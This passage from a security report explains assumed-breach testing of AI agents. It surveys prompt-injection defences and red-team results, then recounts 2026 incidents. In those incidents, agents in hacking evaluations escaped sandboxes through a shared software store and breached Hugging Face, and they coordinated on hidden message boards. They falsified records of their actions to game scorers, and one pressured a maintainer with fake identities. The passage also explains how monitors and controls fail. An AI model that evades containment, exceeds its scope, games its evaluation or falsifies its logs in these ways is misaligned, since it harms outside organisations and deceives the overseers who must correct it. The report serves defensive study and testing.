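or all the records of all those hotels, even if the user was working on only one. Baig and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls the agent completely, and require the defence to hold anyway. A defence that meets this requirement is just as strong if the next model turns out to be easier to fool.

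### What scripted actions have found

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) comes closest to a full test of this kind, though Jing doesn't call it an assumed-breach test. Jing, an independent researcher, built a set of checks between an agent and a computer's operating system and tested it on 313 fixed cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file.

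The main result covers 117 of the disguised actions and excludes five that could not have run on any system. With no controls, 115 of the 117 succeeded. A filter that reads the text of each command stopped 64 of those, and a fuller set of policy checks stopped another 15. An operating-system sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36, a failure rate of 25% on the actions that the earlier checks missed. Nine of the 117 actions (7.7%) got past all the controls. Jing counted a request for human approval as a success for the attacker, on the assumption that a hijacked agent might approve its own request.

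One control checks that a file has not changed since its approval. It stopped none of the 117 disguised commands, but adding it raised the share of tampering attempts that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. A script that contained only disguised commands would have made this control look useless.

The 7.7% depends on Jing's model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also sent 94 of the disguised actions to the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The rates are close, but the two methods often disagreed about individual actions. In the model, a sandbox that prevents writing to a file also prevents deleting it. In one case, the real sandbox let the agent delete a decoy file on another drive and gave no warning.

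According to Jing, the tests found four faults in the checks that no design review had caught. For example, an agent could get approval for a harmless file, then swap in a different one and run it. It could also use one approval twice. Even without an attack, the log silently lost 31% of the records when eight processes wrote to it at once. These results come from one author testing his own design, and other systems will have other faults. Still, a document describing the approval system would probably not have revealed these four.

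Even a single scripted action can expose a missing control. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) gave LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, a fixed "compromised" output requesting that a merchant's payouts be redirected to an attacker's account. With default settings, LangChain made the change on a mock payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's own check, which compares the account with a list the operator maintains, blocked the same request.

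LangChain and the two other toolkits he examined let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none of them checks whether a particular use of a tool is acceptable. The office assistant's developer would need to distinguish permission to send email from permission to send a particular file to a particular person.

### What a script misses

A scripted test doesn't adapt, so it finds only the attacks that somebody has already thought of. After finding that the agent could request any hotel its user was entitled to see, Baig and colleagues removed the hotel's name from the requests the agent could make. A test that tried a list of forbidden requests would then have found no failures, because the agent could no longer ask for the wrong hotel. But in 12 of 56 trials, live agents got around the restriction by forging the record of which hotels they were working on, which the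 system had stored where they could edit it.

Testers can reduce the problem by running the script first and then using an attacker who sees each refusal and tries again. Over 40 rounds, Mellafe Zuvic told another model why his check refused its attempts. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and the check blocked them all. That is encouraging, but with only 29 attempts, the attacker's true success rate could still be nearly 10%, and a more capable attacker might have found an attack that this model missed.

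The list also contains only forbidden actions, but an attacker may be able to do harm with permitted ones. *Kairos* (2026) makes this point about sandboxes, which limit where an agent's actions have effects but not how it uses its legitimate access. If the office assistant is allowed to reply to customers, a hijacked one could send a customer false bank details through an approved tool to an approved recipient. To catch this, the testers would have to examine the message's content, which usually takes judgement.

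Human confirmation is another control that a script can only partly test. The script can check that the approval request appears and names the right file, but not whether a busy employee will read it or whether a hijacked agent could write a persuasive explanation to go with it.

### Two flaws that looked useless

The US government's test of ChatGPT Agent shows the value of asking what changes after a hijack. OpenAI reports that early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand its architecture, and that the team later attacked the released version. In July 2025, the team found two previously unknown conventional software vulnerabilities, partly with the help of ChatGPT Agent itself.

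At first, CAISI thought the product's other security measures made both flaws impossible to exploit. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's account attributes it to CAISI.) The team then got around those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about 50% of the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

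Security teams commonly rate a flaw by how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage would follow. A flaw behind a working protection gets a low rating because nobody can reach it, but that rating is valid only while the protection works. OpenAI describes several of the protections that CAISI bypassed as AI-based. The flaws looked useless as long as those protections were expected to work, but a hijack defeated the protections. Rating each finding separately misses the risk of combining the flaws with a hijack.

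The same could happen with the office assistant. Suppose the company's file server has a flaw that only a request from inside the company's network can trigger. The security staff might reasonably give it a low priority, since an outsider can't send such a request. But the assistant works inside the network and reads email from outsiders, so testers who assume it is hijacked must also assume that anyone with the employee's address can use it to reach the flaw. A team that adopts assumed-breach testing should therefore recheck the findings it has dismissed for any that are harmless only if the model hasn't been hijacked.

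OpenAI doesn't describe the flaws technically, give the number of trials behind the 50%, or say which part of the chain it repaired. It presumably repaired the conventional part, since nobody knows how to eliminate hijacking in a day. We also can't infer from one case how often low-rated findings combine into something serious, and most of them may be harmless.

### The four failures NVIDIA kept finding

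NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team. The testers attacked live agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When they managed to exploit one, they typically saw the same four failures:

- The agent had no access control. Some agents held individual employees' credentials but took instructions from any authorised user of the internal network.
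- Its tools could run arbitrary code, either directly or by changing files that other software would later run.
- Nothing restricted its outbound network connections, so the testers could send data out or connect directly to the machine it ran on.
- Passwords and access tokens were stored in plain text where the agent could read them.

Each failure makes the others worse. A tester who can talk to somebody else's agent can ask it to run code, use the code to look for passwords, send those passwords out over the network, and then use them without the agent. Where NVIDIA's testers faced strict network rules, they had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The agents sometimes began refusing requests, and the testers had to restart the session. But network rules alone did not protect the passwords, because the testers could often get the agent to reveal them in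 the chat.

Developers most often tried to prevent such attacks by instructing the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes adding a second model to judge its inputs or outputs. The testers reliably got past these defences by posing as administrators, escalating their requests gradually, or asking for something routine, such as installing a software package, that had a harmful side effect. A second model has difficulty blocking harmful routine requests because it has to approve legitimate ones.

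NVIDIA concludes that controls must operate outside the model, where an attacker can't get past them by persuading the model. Its recommendations start with access control, followed by a sandbox for any code the agent runs, a ban on all network connections except those the task needs, and a separate store for secrets. They end with using a more recent model. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many failures it found, and the sandboxes it recommends include its own product, OpenShell. The order of the recommendations also suits the agents it mostly tested, which people reach through chat. Access control would do little for the office assistant, because the attacker writes to an authorised user and never talks to the assistant directly.

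Jing tested instructions as a defence by giving three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations, but this figure overstates how often they allowed them outright, because Jing again counted asking for confirmation as permission. That scoring does less to explain the models' inconsistency. When Jing gave a model the same case five times, with its randomness setting at zero, all five answers agreed in only about half to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

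#### How far outside is far enough?

A control outside the model can still fail if it is part of the application running the agent. Many agents run inside an application that inspects each tool request before carrying it out. In separate guidance on sandboxes, NVIDIA explains that the application can no longer monitor a program once that program starts another one, so an attacker can use an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating system limits still apply because they cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

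An SC Media article by a Sophos author describes a setup in which the agent asks for a tool by name and a separate process adds the password, so the model never sees it. But if the agent can still choose the web address, a hijacked agent could have the process send the password to an attacker. The article therefore recommends fixing the address too, so that the agent chooses only the tool and a few permitted values. It also warns that sandboxes are weaker than they look. Agents have escaped from some, occasionally by themselves, and a sandboxed agent with secrets and internet access can leak those secrets without escaping.

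### What strict controls cost

The usual reply is that an agent with so many restrictions is not much use. Under the *Rule of Two*, for example, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. The office assistant does all three. To comply, it would have to give up reading strangers' emails, accessing confidential files, or sending messages on its own, each of which is a large part of its job. SC Media reports that pilot projects have failed because constraints made the agents ineffective.

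Researchers have measured the drawbacks of CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, more closely. CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The second reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. A hostile email can affect the second model's summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

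In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared CaMeL with several other defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks for agents. They used 15 freely downloadable models, mostly small. In Progent, IPIGuard, DRIFT and CaMeL, the agent's own model writes the rules, plan or program that software then enforces. Their own design, CapLite, takes its rules from the tools' descriptions instead.

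| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks and used over three times as much computing. *AgentSys* (2026) also found that, when the agent ran on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only about 30% of ordinary tasks and used about seven times as many tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and their number roughly determines how much computing is needed.

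Some of the security in these figures comes from agents failing to complete their tasks. With four of the 15 models, DRIFT let no attacks through but completed fewer than 10% of the tasks under attack.

*CapLite* and *AgentSys* both propose rivals to CaMeL. Small models are a hard test for CaMeL because they often can't write a program that runs. One of the 15 models failed to produce a working program 68% of the time, and within the Gemma family the failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe CaMeL's penalty in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest, though one of them also helped create CaMeL. The penalty for a company using a leading model is probably well below the one in the table.

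The loss of performance can still be high for some kinds of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to plan in advance for everything that might appear there. The paper reports keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts works. On the first attempt, the figure was 28%. The increase in computing was more modest, at 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent.

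Tasks that depend on what the agent reads are the hardest to protect this way. If an employee tells the office assistant to do whatever the attached checklist requires, the steps are in untrusted material, and a planner that can't see the checklist can't plan them. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works, most defences can't support such tasks. Asking a person to approve the steps solves the problem, but the agent no longer works automatically.

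These defenses also give incomplete protection. Foerster and colleagues tricked their agent with a false cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement while following its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One found a hostile instruction in a database and correctly treated it as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included that data in its request to a third agent, which treated the request as its user's instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent followed its own rules. The experiment ran without CaMeL's policies on tool requests, which might have blocked the email.

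Simpler controls can interfere much less with ordinary work. Jing's full system refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The policy checks had allowed all six, but the sandbox then blocked them. Jing traces the problem to a mismatch between the folders each control allowed the agent to use.

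## What did the 2026 incidents show about cascading failures?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents taking tests of hacking ability attacked real organisations. The agents were trying to pass the tests, and no outsider had hijacked them. The barriers that should have contained them either failed or were never there. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed such cases within about two weeks of one another. None of the three names an assumed-breach test that would have exposed the weakness beforehand, so the tests suggested below are inferences from the published accounts.

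### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The agents that broke into its systems were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes the barriers around the agents.

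| Barrier | State during the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking requests | Switched off | The agents had nothing to get past |
| The system prompt and automatic review of risky actions used in OpenAI's products | Not in use | The agents had nothing to get past |
| Separation of the agents from one another | On | Agents exchanged messages through a shared software store |
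| Sandbox around each agent | On | Two agents took control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes |
| Block on internet access | On | It stopped a direct attempt, but agents got out through the software store |
| Security monitoring | On | It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| Staff who could stop the test | On call | They let it continue after the first alert, restarted it after the second and shut it down after the third |

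The software store was OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog product. Agents often need to install software packages, and OpenAI didn't want agents to download these from the internet themselves, so the store downloaded them instead. The agents were therefore connected to the store, which was connected to the internet.

The trouble began in May, two months before the attack, when agents in training discovered that they could leave notes for one another in the store, using a shared password that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. Monitoring detected their network scans the next day. Responders traced the scans to the evaluation and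 saw that agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July, and the investigation that followed revealed the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared password and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board that worked differently.

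On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next day agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems and then ran commands on them. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single data-processing worker to administrator-level access in several clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services. They ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some barriers held, such as the Hugging Face permissions that stopped one agent from using a worker's credentials to read the cluster's stored secrets.

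### Who noticed, and what stopped the attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security signals and pick out the serious ones. The company closed the routes the agents had used, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

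OpenAI's third alert, on 19 July, was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders began shutting down the runs about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

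No barrier at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The attack ended because of Hugging Face's response and some luck. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July. Many runs had ended by then, including those of every coordinator they identified, and the agents had found little that helped them with their tests. The attack might have continued if the runs had been longer.

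Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary of its technical timeline that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered them from the logs of one outside machine that the agents used as a base, so the full number may be higher.

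The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face believed that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had been given impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

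The two reports also seem to disagree about whether agents succeeded in tampering with their records. OpenAI says that, as far as it observed, none of the agents' attempts affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of at least one action in about 7% of the transcripts they analysed, although every case they found was a small trial. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, but a monitor that relied on the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received would have read some false information.

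The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active. In this case, the agreed scope did not cover how effective the safeguards were. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. The account of which barriers failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

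### Two barriers that depended on one store

An agent that could misuse the store could get past both the separation between agents and the block on internet access, which made this a common-cause failure. A cascade followed because OpenAI had built the barriers for isolated agents, and agents that could communicate were harder to contain. Credentials that one agent found became available to hundreds of others, and some agents gave up their own chances of passing so that they could run experiments for the group.

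Training also linked the failures. OpenAI reports that the research model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, and that training rewarded agents for using improvised channels like these. Agents running on that model then rebuilt the board in July. Replacing the store in early July had removed the agents' access to it but had not changed the habits the model had learned.

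A test of one sandbox would probably have found little wrong, because direct connections to the internet failed as intended. A better assumed-breach test would have run a script with administrator control of a copy of the store, then checked whether the script could pass a harmless marker from one sandbox to another or send one to an outside address. Testers could have done this without finding the flaw that the agents used in July, which neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

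The same test would have been useful between the discovery of the compromise on 5 July and the restart on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but any new flaw in the rebuilt store would again put agents within reach of the internet.

It would also have been worth running a drill to test whether the on-call staff would stop the run after an alert like the one on 27 June. Monitoring worked that day, and the responders understood much of what they saw, but the shutdown came 22 days later. OpenAI would still have done well on a test that measured only time to detection.

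### The UK institute's open internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach real systems. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

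Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and none of the 44 runs with other models went wrong. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on the code-sharing website GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Misbehaviour in one run made misbehaviour in later runs easier, even though the sandboxes separating the agents from AISI's own systems were intact.

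AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. But with the classifiers off and the internet open, little except the model's own judgement prevented an agent from attacking outsiders. When that judgement failed, no other safeguard was in place to block the action, so this was a single failure rather than a cascade.

The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain what the agents could do on the internet. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't finish the task without exceeding its scope, though other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

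AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agents knew their targets were real. Its technical report, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that at one point the models recognised they were dealing with the real GitHub.

On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but some of the behaviour had begun three days earlier. People outside the institute had stopped the worst attempts. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. Detection was also partly luck, because an agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer.

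A useful assumed-breach test here would have replaced the model with a script that posted harmless markers to outside accounts owned by the testers, who could then have timed how long it took anyone to notice. Many of those posts would have gone through, because AISI had allowed the access. AISI would have learned how much it was relying on the model's good behavior before it ran a capable one.

### Tests that were online by mistake

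Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests on OpenAI's models, told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. According to OpenAI, a fictional target's name happened to match a real web domain, and a model used a basic security weakness to break into the real website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. The model then found and used credentials to operate the site.

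This is the clearest example of a cascade between two safeguards, although OpenAI doesn't call it one. A model that believes it is offline has good reason to treat every website it can reach as part of the simulation, so when the isolation failed, the model also had less reason to hold back. Neither testing the model in a properly isolated environment nor testing the network without the model would reveal this.

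Testers could look for the problem by assuming the isolation has already failed. They would tell the model it is offline, leave it a route to a decoy website they own that looks unrelated to the task, and see whether it attacks the site or stops.

Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents in the same test environment involving other developers, but doesn't name those developers.

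A connection check before each run would catch the simplest misconfigurations. To find out what happens when that check fails, testers could connect a copy of the environment to the internet and have a script contact an address they own. If the message arrives and nobody gets an alert, the test depends on one setting being right. Cases went back to April, so this seems the most important thing for Anthropic to have known.

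### Why the incidents don't provide a failure rate

These cases are a selected sample, because an incident becomes public only if a safeguard fails, somebody notices and the organisation discloses it. We therefore can't conclude from three bad months that sandboxes usually fail, or from the small number of disclosures that they usually hold.

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the July experiments used the message board. This isn't the share of agents capable of finding a way around the barriers, because once one agent had set up the board, the others only had to find it. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 is a real proportion, but it comes from one challenge, with settings that customers don't get.

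DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports an earlier AISI finding that all five leading models it tested had tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, at rates of 8% to 14%. AISI considers these rates a lower bound. They suggest how often a test's containment may have to deal with an uncooperative model, but not how often the containment works.

A single incident is enough to prove that a dependency exists. OpenAI learned from one route through the software store that two of its barriers relied on the store.

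### The hazard of switching a safeguard off

OpenAI and AISI had a good reason to disable the classifiers. A classifier that blocks hacking would prevent testers from measuring how well the model can hack, and developers need to know that to decide what safeguards a product requires. But disabling the classifier removes a safeguard while testers are encouraging the model to use its most dangerous abilities, so the test needs containment that works without it.

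That containment also has to withstand whatever abilities the test might reveal. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, so it was risky to run it behind a barrier that one unknown flaw could open. AISI admits to a similar problem. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

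Running the test on a copy of the live system doesn't solve this, because the victims in these incidents were outsiders rather than users of that system.

Setting the classifiers to raise alerts without blocking anything would probably not have helped. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But the tasks consist of hacking, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, and staff would soon have learned to ignore the alerts. A monitor for such a test needs to distinguish attacks on the intended target from attacks on anything else.

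OpenAI has some encouraging evidence for monitors of that kind. In preliminary experiments, the automatic review in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it checked. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But the company made these estimates itself, after it knew what to look for. They also cover only detection, which wasn't enough on 27 June.

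A more reliable precaution is to disconnect the test environment from outside networks. AISI, for example, wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but testers could often supply a broad set of tools in advance instead. This would make the test less realistic, because real attackers can look for new tools as they go. For a model whose abilities are unknown, the loss of realism seems worth accepting until testers have checked the containment.

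Assumed-breach tests create the same hazard whenever they begin by disabling a layer or supplying an unsafeguarded model. Testers can reduce it by checking the containment with a script and letting a live model into the environment only if that check passes.

### What the organisations changed

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It announced both steps on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Irregular paused its evaluations too, and added safeguards to the test environment.

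AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, and says all its other evaluations already had these controls. Staff will have to justify internet access instead of treating it as the default. The institute is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, checking that tasks can be solved as intended, and looking through past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It plans to have METR review the incident independently.

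Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own machines instead. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need one.

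OpenAI has made the most extensive changes. It removed the software store from the research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and across the wider cluster. The new design accounts for an attacker who may already have taken over any single agent's workload, service or machine. This is the "assume breach" principle, although OpenAI doesn't use that name. The company is also working towards having AI agents continuously attack the environment to check that the controls still work.

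Whether the two sets of network controls are independent depends on details such as who can change them and with which credentials. OpenAI gives no figures for how often one set fails when the other has. The software store also seemed a sensible precaution until agents attacked it, so the new controls need to be attacked in testing too, assuming an attacker already controls one of them.

OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity when its reasoning monitors raise one of the most serious alerts about it, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If a similar rule had covered the network alert of 27 June, the on-call staff would have had to stop the evaluation two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

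## How does it differ from an end-to-end penetration test?

In an end-to-end test of OpenAI's barriers, the testers would have had to find the unknown flaw in the software store, as the agents did. The assumed-breach test suggested for that case would have skipped this step.

| | Assumed-breach test | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Past one or more layers, with a recorded foothold | Outside, with only what a real attacker would have |
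| Question answered | If this layer fails, what can the attacker do next? | Can this attacker get all the way through in the time available? |
| Coverage of inner layers | Any layer behind the foothold, as often as testers like | Only the layers that attacks happen to reach |
| Realism | Depends on whether a real attacker could get the foothold | High, provided the defenders don't know about the test |
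| Cost | Low per attempt, often on a duplicate system | High, with months of skilled work on a live system |
| Repeatability | Good, since testers can rerun the same trials after every change | Poor, since the system and its staff will have changed by the next test |
| Meaning of a clean result | The remaining layers held against these attacks from this foothold | These attackers failed, but some layers may never have faced an attack |

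"Penetration test" can also mean a much narrower exercise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for testing financial firms, notes that conventional penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation. They don't assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and procedures. The regulation calls the broader exercise "threat-led penetration testing", which is the closest equivalent in banking to an end-to-end test.

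An end-to-end test takes longer. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows six to nine weeks for gathering intelligence and planning, followed by at least 12 weeks of attacks. Under the framework, most institutions are expected to go about three years between tests because of the cost. TrustedSec's assumed-breach scenarios need at least two or three weeks each. The 12 weeks in TIBER-EU have to cover at least three scenarios, so the difference per scenario is smaller than the totals suggest.

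### How many attempts each method needs

Suppose a system has three independent layers that each miss 5% of attacks, so that one attack in 8,000 gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of attempts $n$ that gives testers a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If each of three layers independently fails on 5% of attempts, the complete system fails on about 1 in 8,000. Testers would need about 24,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the complete system fail, but only about 60 for a single layer. If they test the layers one at a time, they can therefore expect to see all three fail within about 180 attempts in total.

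Now suppose the layers are linked, perhaps because they share training data. The first still misses 5% of attacks, but the next misses 50% of those that get past it, and the last misses 80% of those that beat both. The system lets through

$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.02$$

or one attack in 50, which is 160 times as many as the independent system does.

An end-to-end test might not distinguish the two systems. If testers make 100 attempts and none succeeds, they can exclude only success rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence, and both systems' rates are below that. The clean result is still some evidence that the system is the independent one, which would produce it 99% of the time, compared with 13% for the linked system. But a developer who had built the linked system could still pass and might then describe it as secure. Ruling out a rate of one in 50 takes about 150 clean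 attempts, and ruling out one in 8,000 takes about 24,000.

Testers who start behind the first layer can tell the systems apart much sooner. If they give the middle layer 20 attacks that have already beaten the first, it should miss about ten in the linked system and about one in the independent system.

The figure of 60 attempts per layer, however, applies only with the earlier layers switched off, when each layer might miss 5% of attacks in both systems. Measuring conditional failure rates requires attacks that have already got past the earlier layers. Collecting 60 that got past the first layer takes about 1,200 attempts, and collecting 60 that got past the first two takes about 24,000 if the layers are independent. At the last layer, a tester who relies on chance to find these attacks therefore saves no attempts compared with an end-to-end test.

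Testers can avoid most of this work. Attacks on a filter alone take little effort and are easy to automate, so 1,200 of them may take less effort than a few dozen on the complete system. Testers can also rework an attack until it gets past a layer, as McKenzie and colleagues did, instead of waiting for one that happens to succeed. They can then run each successful attack several times or vary its wording, although 60 versions of one attack provide much less information than 60 different attacks.

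Assumed-breach tests are also much better at exposing a weak inner layer than at establishing how often the whole system fails. If a layer misses three attacks out of 60, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. If all three layers give that result, the best estimate of the whole system's miss rate is one in 8,000, but the rate would be about one in 370 if every layer were at the high end of its range, and about one in 900,000 if every layer were at the low end.

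### What a test that starts inside can miss

An assumed-breach test can't measure how likely the breach is, so that estimate has to come from attacks on the outer layer, records of past incidents or an end-to-end test.

Testers can also miss faults in the connections between layers, because they choose a foothold from a map of the system that may be wrong. Suppose the office assistant reads calendar invitations as well as email, but the incoming filter checks only email. A tester who places a hostile email behind the filter will learn a lot about the permissions but won't discover that invitations go unchecked. End-to-end testing found OpenAI's unchecked routes for harmful biological material, which were faults of this kind.

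A third problem is that getting past the safeguards can weaken an attack. In the FAR.AI study, the text that defeated the classifiers made the model's answers worse, so an attacker who starts behind the classifiers may do better than one who has to beat them. He also leaves fewer traces for defenders to notice. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide by mnemonic, a security firm that carries out these tests for banks, describes a case where the firm's red team controlled a server and wanted the login credentials of an administrator who seldom used it. Instead of asking for a password, the team had the client get an equivalent administrator to log in, then stole the credentials from the server as an intruder would. This gave the defenders traces they could have noticed, which they would not have had if the client had handed over a password in private.

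People and procedures are the hardest part to reproduce. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of British financial institutions and reports that some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who they were talking to. A tester who starts with a stolen password has no reason to ring the helpdesk. An AI provider has similar staff, such as those who restore banned accounts or vet customers for trusted access, and a test that grants the account doesn't test them either.

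The European Commission also requires end-to-end tests to be kept secret from security staff, so that staff are no more alert than usual. An assumed-breach test can be kept secret too, but one run on a duplicate system seldom is.

### Does starting inside exaggerate the risk?

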